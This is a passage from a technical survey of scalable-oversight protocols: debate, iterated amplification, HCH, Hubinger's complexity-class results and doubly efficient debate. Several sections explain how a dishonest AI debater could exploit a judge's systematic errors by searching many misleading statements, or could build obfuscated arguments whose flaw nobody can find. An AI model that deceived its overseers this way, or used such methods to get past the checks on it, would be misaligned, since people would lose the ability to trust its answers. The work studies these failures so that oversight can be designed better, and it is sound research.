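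A better-informed person is also not always a better judge, because someone with strong opinions about the subject may be unable to set them aside and check one step as instructed. By contrast, an algorithm with more time can still run the old procedure, so extra computing power never reduces what the designer can achieve.

One of the 2018 paper's examples shows what being above the threshold would involve. Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, which may be full of terms the judge doesn't know. The judge only has to decide whether the conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept, and Alice can't switch to another objection because she has already said where the first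 mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks valid.

"AI safety via debate" also raises concerns about arguments that depend on weighing evidence or on concepts nobody has formalised. It comes closest to a claim about strong judges when it says the theory suggests a "sufficiently sophisticated judge under simple conditions" could overcome such difficulties. It adds that this may fail if AI systems rely on powerful but informal reasoning, or if people cannot formalise how they judge. The passage is about a judge who is sophisticated enough, and doesn't address what happens as sophistication grows without limit.

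If people fall short as judges, Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions, or training judges with practice. It may also be enough to know which questions people cannot judge. If the judge's opinion still swings with every new statement at the end of the debate, which is easy to measure, the method is not working. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight protocols, so AI assistance alone does not put a judge above the threshold. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a separate matter, how much information a judge can take in, as a special class of debate.

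### How debaters exploit a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of possible final statements, scattered at random. A dishonest debater who picks a final statement blindly wins 1% of the time. If the debater can instead choose among 1,000 false statements and predict the judge's response to each, the probability that at least one would win is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%.

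| Judge's error rate | 10 statements to choose from | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes but the debater can search ten times as many statements, almost all the benefit of the better judge is lost. When the debater has 1,000 statements to choose from, the judge must misjudge no more than about one statement in 100,000 to keep the chance that the debater finds a misjudged one below 1%.

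The calculation assumes that a judge who misjudges a statement once will misjudge it the same way every time. Debaters with more computing power therefore find more of these blind spots, as well as better arguments. Theorem 1 includes only the better arguments, because its judge has no blind spots. If the mistakes were momentary slips, a debater could not seek them out, and a majority vote over repeated readings would remove most of them.

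An honest reply can correct a mistake if the judge recognises that the reply is sound. Suppose Alice has 1,000 false arguments to choose from, Bob has one sound refutation of each, and the judge fails to recognise 1% of the refutations. The probability that Alice can find an argument Bob cannot successfully answer is again 99.996%. If Bob has two refutations of each argument, and the judge's mistakes about them are independent, both fail for one argument in 10,000 and Alice's chance drops to 9.5%. With three refutations, it is about 0.1%.

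A judge with a firm false belief may reject all three refutations for the same reason, in which case more refutations do not help. The debate also has to end, and if Bob speaks last and can choose from 1,000 misleading replies, he can exploit the judge in the same way even when Alice is right. Another turn for Alice helps only if it narrows the dispute to a statement so simple that the judge almost never gets it wrong.

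Debaters exploited a judge's errors on a small scale in Irving and colleagues' 2018 image experiment, where they revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a fixed classifier. The classifier's errors were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not refute that lie by pointing to a black area where an 8 would have been white. Debate still improved the classifier's accuracy overall, so exploitable errors do not always outweigh the benefit of better evidence.

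*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may change the human's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors. This makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but Alice may also lose when she is right if her only argument depends on a few answers that Bob can change.

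The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People might answer 99.9% of everyday questions correctly and still get every question in a debate wrong, if trained debaters steer every query into the other 0.1%. Irving notes that the questions debaters ask can be read from their behaviour, but one must still assume that people answer enough of them correctly. Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that judgements made with more effort, such as those of expert teams with more time, could provide some evidence. Failing that, one could raise ε until the system starts to lose its usefulness and then lower it slightly, though this sets the value by what the system can tolerate rather than by what is safe.

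Irving has also described debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation that consults people at many points. This raises the questions of whether the full computation would give safe answers and whether training produces debaters who follow it faithfully. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, and perfect debaters would then deliver a bad result.

### The reading on which debate reaches only NP

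According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, a polynomial-time judge can answer questions in NP by judging directly and questions in PSPACE by judging a debate. The gap comes from what the judge may assume about the debaters. A judge who relies on optimal play can assume that the opponent could not have refuted any statement left unchallenged. A judge who assumes nothing about the debaters has only the transcript. If a polynomial-length transcript convinces this judge that the answer is "yes", the transcript is itself a short, checkable proof, so the problem is in NP.

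In the prime-counting debate, suppose Alice correctly claims that there are 25 primes up to 100, and Bob's choices lead to the number 97. The judge has checked seven sums and tested one number. From these checks alone, the judge knows that 97 is prime but almost nothing about the other 99 numbers, and can't rule out a mistake elsewhere in the range. The judge has reason to believe the total only if Bob could have picked any half with a wrong count and would have done so.

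Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) defends a version of debate in which the judge weighs each claim on its merits. Demski expects a human judge to accept some bad arguments at first, but assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. Later statements then correct the judge's mistakes and add no computational power, or as Demski puts it, "the pspace capabilities of debate are eaten up by error correction". For example, suppose a judge has to approve a route for a travelling salesman and could check the distance, but instead approves any route that the AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful". The opponent's explanation only gets the judge back to checking the distance, which gives NP.

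Demski also wanted to stop a losing debater from continuing to argue in the hope of getting the last word. A debater who made a seemingly decisive objection would gain one point, and the opponent would lose two. If the penalty were only one point, a lie that earned a point would raise the debater's expected score whenever it might go unrefuted. With a two-point penalty, it does so only if the chance of refutation is below one half.

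Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the PSPACE result is meant to give a sense of how far debate amplifies a judge's abilities, and that he knew of nobody who took it as proof of safety on messy questions. He also objected that under the new scoring, the first debater could lie and the second might stay silent for fear of losing two points to a dishonest counter-objection. If every argument, honest or not, has an objection that would convince the judge, the debaters see no difference between honesty and dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable outcome. If some honest arguments have no convincing objection, and the debate is long enough to reach them, the honest side also gets the last word under ordinary zero-sum rules. Demski accepted that the case for the new scoring rested on odd assumptions, but still doubted that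 unanswerable honest arguments exist, and thought it safer to assume that misleading objections always exist and hope that they are harder to find.

Another commenter objected that if the judge cannot trust claims deeper in the argument, a question with an exponentially large explanation might need exponentially many debates. Demski responded by limiting the claim to problems like the travelling salesman's, where a short explanation exists, and then strengthening the judge in stages. Once training has produced reliable debaters, the designers would freeze them and let the judge consult them while training the next generation. In the idealised model, each generation raises the judge one level in the polynomial hierarchy, because a judge who can consult a system at level j and hears one further statement reaches level j + 1. Any fixed number of generations therefore stays within the hierarchy.

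The NP and PSPACE results are compatible because they describe the same polynomial-time judge, but only the PSPACE result assumes a guarantee about the debaters. That result is relevant to a trained system only to the extent that there is reason to believe the guarantee holds. Without the guarantee, the transcript can prove at most NP claims to the judge, and a judge who makes mistakes may not be able to verify even all of those.

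### Claims that go beyond the theorem

Readers who take "in the limit" to describe judges may draw several conclusions that the 2018 theorem does not support. The left column below lists possible readings, not quotations.

| Possible reading | What the theory supports |
|---|---|
| With a wise enough judge, debate finds the truth about anything. | With perfect debaters and polynomially many statements, a suitable error-free, polynomial-time judge gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem. |
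| As judges improve, debate can settle harder questions. | With a fixed number of statements, each level of judge strength adds one level of reach. With polynomially many, reach stays at PSPACE until the judge can go beyond PSPACE alone. |
| Stronger debaters make the verdict more reliable. | This holds for optimal play before an error-free judge. Before a judge with fixed blind spots, stronger debaters may also find more of them. |
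| A judge who is right 99% of the time makes debate 99% reliable. | This can fail badly when the debaters choose which statements the judge sees. |
| The judge can verify any answer in PSPACE. | The judge can pick the winner. The transcript proves the answer without assumptions about the debaters only for problems in NP. |

The phrase "logarithmic oversight suffices", in the abstract of the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, invites a similar misreading. The theorem behind it is about how many bits a deterministic, error-free judge must inspect when the debaters are all-powerful. It does not show that a few opinions from a fallible person would be enough.

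## 2018 to 2020: amplification with a fixed human and a growing tree

Iterated amplification is an oversight protocol in which a person splits a question they cannot answer alone into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the results. Unlike debate, it has no opponent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training the model to predict the combined answer so that it can better help the person with harder questions. The person's work on each question stays bounded, while the model improves and the tree of consultations implied by each answer grows.

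### How the training works

In Christiano and colleagues' example, a person compares two designs for a city's public transport. People may judge the designs badly, and it takes ten years to see how one turns out. The person asks the model which design is more useful, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. The model answers each question separately, and the person weighs the answers, which involves value judgements such as how much risk to accept. Each question can be split again, for instance by route or passenger group.

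A person, H, asks a model, M, a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, so that later ones can depend on earlier answers. M learns to predict the final answer that H reaches with this help. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and it generates M's training data in H's place.

At first M answers at random, and H can answer only questions that need no help. M learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and M learns these too. If all goes well, M ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H". With three subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting would put 59,049 copies of H at the bottom of the tree. Nobody assembles this team, because each training example splits a question only once, and M may learn a quite different way of reaching the same answers.

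Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of H. In one problem, a rule rearranges 64 items, and M must work out where an item ends up after the rule has been applied up to 63 times. To follow an item through 40 rearrangements, the program asks where it is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after another 20. M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program. The program's rules for splitting questions stayed the same as the problems grew from size 8 to 64. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

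### HCH

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines "imitative amplification" as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human H who can consult M. If the imitation became perfect, M would answer every question as H would with M's help, that help would be what H would say with M's help, and so on. Theorists call this idealised result HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an infinite tree of copies of H, each with the same limited time, passing questions down and answers up. Answering a question takes only a finite part of the tree, as long as every chain of subquestions ends in one H can answer alone.

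HCH can solve the game with switches and a lamp. On Alice's turn, H asks one copy who would win if she turned the next switch on, and another who would win if she turned it off. If either copy names Alice, so does H. On Bob's turn, H names Alice only if both copies do. Once every switch is set, H traces the wiring to see who won. With 100 switches, the tree has 100 levels and about 10^30 copies of H at the bottom, but no copy asks more than two questions. Since this game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, HCH can solve every problem in that class.

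A debate about the same game would follow a single path down the tree. Irving considers both amplification and debate ways to avoid taking every branch and having to "do the full exponential work".

### One machine step per call

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied the complexity analysis of debate to other training methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the human H runs in polynomial time, that training and the resulting models can be arbitrarily strong, and that H can consult the model M as an oracle during training. Under his definition, a proposal accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer that problem correctly. A model is optimal if, given H's strategy, it has the lowest possible loss, which is the penalty that training is meant to reduce.

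As in the 2018 debate theorem, H's strategy may differ between problems but must work for questions of every size. H need not be able to check M's answers. Someone who knew that M was optimal could trust its answers, but the definition gives no way to find out whether M is optimal.

For imitative amplification, the loss is the average over questions q of

−log(the probability that M gives to the answer H(q, M)),

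where H(q, M) is H's answer to q with M's help. If M gives that answer a probability of one half, the loss on the question is about 0.69. If M is certain of it, the loss is zero. A model with zero loss on every question therefore satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for all q.

Now take any problem in PSPACE and a Turing machine T that solves it with polynomial memory. A snapshot of T records its internal state, the symbol under its reading head, and the tape on either side. H follows two rules:

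1. Given the original question, write down T's starting snapshot, pass it to M, and repeat M's answer.
2. Given a snapshot, carry out one step of T. If T has now finished, report its verdict. Otherwise pass the new snapshot to M and repeat M's answer.

Both rules take polynomial time because the tape has polynomial length. M's answers are correct by induction from the end of the computation. When T has one step left, H finds the verdict unaided, and an optimal M gives the same verdict. When T has two steps left, H carries out one and asks M about a snapshot with one step left, which M gets right. The same reasoning applies to each earlier snapshot, back to the starting one. It would fail if the chain of questions had no end. If H asked M the original question again, any answer would satisfy M(q) = M(q), and an optimal model could give a wrong one.

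If T has 1,000 bits of memory, it can run for about 10^301 steps, and HCH would use a separate copy of H for each step. In Hubinger's model, H carries out one step and calls M once for the result of all the remaining steps, so M does the exponential work. In the comments on the post, Hubinger and a reader agreed that H runs in polynomial time only if a call to M counts as a single step, however much computation M needs to answer.

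### Hubinger's list and its correction

Hubinger grouped the proposals by the largest class he could show that each one accesses. He said he was not a complexity theorist, and his proofs give only lower bounds, so a proposal may access a larger class than the one he listed. He soon had to move three proposals up the list after a commenter sketched a proof that the basic form of HCH accesses the exponential-time class EXP. Hubinger published a full version of the proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* in July 2020.

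| Proposal | How it trains the model | First list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Copy H working alone | P | P |
| Debate | Win arguments before H | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | Copy H working with M | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | Earn the approval of H working with M | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Maximise a learned copy of the ratings that H gives with M's help | PSPACE | EXP |
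| Market making | Predict H's view after an adversary has tried to change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debate, with questions to separate copies of the opponent | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | Copy H working with M, with pointers to stored text | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | As market making, with pointers to stored text | R | R |

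R is the class of decidable problems, those that some algorithm always answers correctly in finite time. H is limited to polynomial time in every row. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling match weak HCH because H can rate an answer by how close it is to the one H would have given with M's help.

Hubinger's first proof reached only PSPACE because each question contained the whole tape. A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, which H doesn't have time to copy. In the corrected proof, H asks M about one cell at a time. H can ask for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after i steps, or for the symbol j cells away from the head at that step.

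To work out the state after step i, H asks for the state, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side after step i − 1, then applies the machine's rules. To find a symbol elsewhere on the tape, H works out which way the head moved and asks about the same cell one step earlier. Eventually the questions reach step 0, where H knows the answers. The questions stay short because they identify the step i and the cell j by number. A machine that runs for 10^30 steps might use 10^30 cells, but about 60 digits are enough to specify any cell at any step.

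These questions branch, and the same question often appears in different branches. A computation of 100 steps produces only about 10,000 different questions, but HCH would need about 4 × 10^38 copies of H because every copy starts from scratch. A model could work out each answer once and reuse it.

Weak HCH ranks above debate in the corrected list because it limits the length of each question but not the number of levels in the tree. Alternating machines with polynomial memory reach EXP for the same reason. If amplification allowed only polynomially many levels, it would reach only PSPACE, because a polynomial-space machine could search the tree, as it can for debate. The difference between the two classes therefore comes from different limits on length, and does not show that copying a human is inherently more powerful than judging an argument.

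### Pointers instead of text

Weak HCH allows only ordinary text in questions and answers. Strong HCH also allows pointers, which are references to text stored elsewhere, and that text may contain further pointers. H can then pass on a very large amount of text by writing a single pointer.

Pointers let Hubinger go back to simulating one machine step per call. He stored the tape as a chain of notes, each with one symbol and pointers to its neighbours. H reads the note under the machine's head, makes the change the machine's rules require, and passes on pointers to the new position. The tape can now have any length, while H's work on each call grows only in proportion to the length of the original question, which H has to copy. The strategy works for any machine that always halts, so strong HCH accesses R.

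H is no stronger in strong HCH than in weak HCH. Strong HCH can solve more problems because its store is unlimited in size and its model can predict the result of any finite computation. The proof also relies on H being able to follow a pointer with little effort, but in a real store the pointers would have to get longer as the number of items grew.

### Is a person a polynomial-time algorithm?

One commenter on Hubinger's list thought these results might be bad news for the proposals. The commenter argued that nobody can build an optimal model, because it would have to solve problems outside P and people cannot build machines that do that. The safety arguments for these proposals describe how the model behaves at equilibrium, when training has made it optimal, so they would not establish that any model people actually train is safe.

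The commenter noted that this argument assumes PSPACE is larger than P, which is unproved. After the correction, the argument no longer needs that assumption for amplification, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

Another commenter replied that P stands for human ability only by analogy. Irving and colleagues had introduced their polynomial-time judge to gain intuition about "fuzzy humans". Applied to actual people, the premise about machines becomes the claim that people cannot build a machine that solves problems they cannot solve themselves, which is much less plausible. The literal reading also implies, absurdly, that no machine can ever solve a problem that people can't, because it assumes that people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it.

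The second commenter wrote that "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits", and gave two examples. A person can work out whether any setting of some switches satisfies a list of fewer than ten clauses about them, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. The same person cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

These examples show that "polynomial-time human" is a poor description of a person. But they don't help the safety arguments, because if P is only an analogy, Hubinger's theorems don't guarantee anything about real people and models either. The first commenter was also willing to accept a version of the premise in which AI gives people only a polynomial speed-up. The second commenter answered that trained models will not be literally optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they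 were, just as a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions gives some reason to trust it. The first commenter pointed out that this was compatible with the original objection.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models do not necessarily carry over to real ones. He did not think this counted against the proposals, but said they would need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium. He regarded his proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

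Other comments clarified what it means for a machine to be confined to P. One reader observed that a laptop can run algorithms for problems outside P, but they soon take too long as the questions grow. Another pointed out that a problem can be in P without anybody knowing a fast algorithm for it. A machine confined to P could therefore still find methods that people had missed, such as a quick way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, which makes the literal reading somewhat less absurd.

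A polynomial speed-up can also be too large for people to keep up with. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post, considers computations that take polynomially more steps when a human has to be able to judge each one. If the number of steps is squared, a million steps for the AI system become a trillion human-judgeable ones.

The remaining part of the objection is that no feasible model can be optimal for questions of every size. This does not rule out a model that correctly answers every question people ask it, but the theorems give no reason to expect one.

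### Subquestions instead of an opponent

Christiano and colleagues compare amplification with debate. In both, AI systems help a person with relevant subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from debaters trained to defend a position on the original question. A debate judge only has to pick a winner, but the human in amplification also has to know what to ask.

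In the debate over a million holiday destinations, the judge doesn't need a plan for searching the list, because Bob searches it. With amplification, H could divide the list in two, ask for the best destination in each half, and compare the two answers. This plan is easy to find, but many questions are harder to divide. In Hubinger's proofs, H already has a complete program for solving the problem, and M only saves H the time it would take to run it.

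Christiano and colleagues set a lower standard for training, under which the subquestions can be inefficient as long as they help at all. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, M can still learn from their combined answer. They also expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a team of people, because the copies can work one after another and have no conflicting interests. Organisations can outperform individuals, which gives this some support, but an organisation can usually give its members more context than a short subquestion contains.

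Errors in the answers can also build up. In the experiments, H's program with M's help was slightly less accurate than M alone was on questions with one less level of splitting, because the program needed several correct subanswers. Suppose that M copies the combined answer correctly 99% of the time, that each answer depends on two subanswers, and that mistakes are independent. After five levels of splitting, the chance of no mistakes anywhere is 53%. After ten levels, it is about one in a billion. An optimal model avoids this problem because it makes no mistakes. In a debate, an opponent who can find a mistake gains by pointing it out, but the basic form of amplification has no one assigned to look for mistakes.

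## 2020 to 2023: honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so either can find a mistake in the other's argument. In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues ran debates between people and learned that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose mistake neither side can find. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved theorems in which only the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

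### Cross-examination

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the answer argued for opposite sides before a judge who did not. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably choose the correct answer.

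Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team had each side make a few short claims per round, and the next round dealt with only one of them. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one of them argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement stays the same. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent questioned the increase in displacement, and both when the opponent questioned the overflow. The honest side had to explain the trick to the judge in 250 characters.

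Cross-examination takes away this freedom. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when the opponent made a particular statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it cannot adapt its answer. With an AI system, this requires only removing the later messages from its input. People cannot be copied, so the team proposed that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

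In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. For example, a panel might have 2^100 switches and a short rule that generates a list of clauses, each naming positions for three switches. Alice claims that some setting of the switches satisfies every clause, but she cannot write it down because it has about 10^30 positions. If Bob asked her about just one clause, she could always name three positions that satisfied it, even if they belonged to no setting that satisfied every clause.

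With cross-examination, Bob picks a clause and asks three separate copies of Alice for the position of one switch each. No copy knows which clause Bob picked, so the copies can only answer from a setting that Alice chose at the start. If no setting satisfies every clause, hers must violate at least one, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find it. The judge then checks three switches. The copies serve the same purpose as the forgetful player in the 1995 game of Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, which also reached NEXP. The gain comes from preventing Alice's copies from coordinating once the debate has begun, not from making the judge or the debaters more powerful.

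The theorem still depends on optimal play, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. Each debater wants its own copies to agree with one another while surprising an opponent that runs on the same model. If the game has no equilibrium, training may have no stable pair of strategies to settle on.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes came across a different problem while arguing both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

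Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, define an obfuscated argument as a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with feasible computation, even if both know one exists. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. The debater asserts a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then asserts that this claim implies the answer, and defends both assertions by the same method.

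The construction can be stated exactly in formal logic. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim F. She picks a statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" is true, because logic counts an if-statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and Bob cannot tell which. Alice can keep splitting each assertion in the same way. After 20 rounds she has about a million assertions, only one of which is false. If Bob has to guess at each split, he has about a one in a million chance of reaching the false one.

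Judges cannot protect themselves by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments, and each contained around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the whole argument.

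### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that such a number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. One test uses the fact that if p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

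Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. A composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, so only the numbers from 2 to 9 need checking. Alice asserts that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and that no number from 6 to 9 does. Bob knows from the remainder that one of these assertions is false, but if he cannot factor 91, he has to guess which. If he correctly chooses 6 to 9, he must then guess between 6–7 and 8–9, and finally between 6 and 7. Overall, he has a one in eight chance of reaching Alice's only false claim about a single number, that 7 does not divide 91. On every other path, the debate ends with a true claim and Alice wins.

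For a 2,048-bit product of two primes, the candidates run up to about 2^1024, and only one is a divisor. Bob needs about 1,024 correct guesses, so his chance is around 1 in 10^308. Alice does not know the divisor either, but she does not need to, so giving the debaters equal abilities does not help.

Bob could instead present his own argument, with a proof that his test for composite numbers is reliable. Alice can reply that this proof must contain a mistake but that she cannot find it, which is what Bob says about hers. Every step in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's, so the judge can tell the two apart only by checking a very large number of steps.

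Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about his test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence in Bob's favour, while his failure to find a divisor would prove little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart in this way. An expert might feel that an argument approaches a problem from an awkward direction, but that feeling comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

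They concluded that, with debaters limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is like NP, except that the computer checking the short proof may flip coins and has a small chance of error. The judge has polynomial time whether or not the debaters are limited, so the drop from NEXP to MA comes entirely from the debaters' limits. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

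A reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. This works for arguments short enough to write down, which again gives MA. Barnes and Christiano also thought that a judge could trust an argument that would fail only if it had many flaws. Researchers took up this idea in 2025.

### Two assumptions about strong debaters

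A theorem that assumes a powerful dishonest debater covers more kinds of deception, but assuming a powerful honest debater weakens the guarantee, because the proof can then rely on refutations that no real system could find. The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and the factoring example undermines only the assumption about the honest one.

In Definition 4.1 of their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debaters' running time but not their opponents'. A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol consists of honest debaters A and B, who run in time P_time, and a judge V, who runs in time V_time and makes q human-judgement queries. Completeness and soundness must hold against every opponent, so an honest debater has to win within P_time even when the opponent has unlimited time. A protocol is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial in the question size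 n, V_time grows at most in proportion to n and to the length of one query, and q grows more slowly than n.

### Running the program again

The simplest of the 2023 protocols resembles the reader's suggestion. All parties start with the same program, which may be written in ordinary language and may include questions for a person. Alice writes out every step of its execution, including her predictions of the person's answers. Bob points to one step he considers wrong. The judge reads only that step and what it depends on, and asks a person at most one question, even if the program takes a million steps.

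Alice's unlimited computing power does not help her here. To reach a false conclusion, she has to write at least one step that does not follow from the others, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. The program determines which claims Alice makes, whereas in the factoring example she chose claims that Bob could not check. If the program is a fast test for composite numbers, she cannot switch to assertions about where the divisors lie.

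Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove several versions of the result. In the table, T is the number of steps the program takes, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of one question to a person. O(·) leaves out constant factors.

| | Theorem 5.1 | Theorem 5.3 | Theorem 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | The same every time | The same every time | Random, with fixed probabilities |
| Cross-examination | No | Yes | Yes |
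| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Dishonest debater's time | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Human-judgement queries | O(1) | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Completeness, soundness | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3/5, 2/5 |

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving game from 1981, but the program now runs for a polynomial number of steps, so an honest debater can compute the states by running it. For a program with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 states, or 20,000 bits. In the protocol of Theorem 5.3, Alice writes everything out and the judge does not have to read whole states, so the judge's work no longer depends on the program's memory, S.

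Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 extend the approach to questions that require a solution or plan. Alice proposes one, and the debate is about whether a checking program would accept it. The honest debater's time limit applies only to defending the plan, so the theorems leave open how long it takes to find a good one.

### Random answers and the K-Lipschitz condition

People often disagree, so in Theorem 6.2 each question to a person gets the answer "yes" with some fixed probability. Alice predicts this probability, and the protocol then draws an answer at random. Every round of the protocol has four steps:

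1. Alice states a probability, p.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part of the sum.
3. If the result is at most p, the program's next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can accept this or end the debate by challenging p. After a challenge, the judge collects r samples of human judgement and rules against Alice if the share of "yes" answers differs from p by at least 1/(4d).

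If p is 0.75 and the copies supply 0.63 and 0.71, the sum is 1.34. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.34, which is less than p, so the next bit is 1. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. This addresses the 2018 problem that a dishonest debater could choose the noise in a simulation. If Bob never challenges Alice, the program's last bit decides the debate without anyone consulting a person.

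Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a review of research on caffeine and learning as an example. Alice leaves out one study and claims that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob challenges this claim, so human raters check the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long program. The theorem therefore requires the program M to be K-Lipschitz at the human-judgement oracle O, which means that for every other oracle O′,

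max over x of |P[M with O answers 1 on x] − P[M with O′ answers 1 on x]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here x is an input to the program and z is a question to a person. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the program's final answer changes by less than K percentage points.

Suppose a program asks 100 separate questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each answer is "yes" with probability 99.9%, the program outputs "yes" 90.5% of the time. Lowering each probability by 0.1 points, to 99.8%, lowers this by 8.6 points, to 81.9%, so K must be at least 86. A program that takes a majority vote is much less sensitive. If each answer is "yes" with probability 90%, the majority changes only when the probabilities fall to around one half, and K never has to exceed 2.5, however many questions the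 program asks.

For any program with T steps, K is at most proportional to T. The number of human-judgement queries grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort on long programs only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

### A constant of 20 million

When K does not depend on T, the number of queries is constant in the theoretical sense. The protocol in the paper's Figure 1 sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192d² log 100, where the logarithm is the natural one. With K = 1, this gives

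d = 150 and r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

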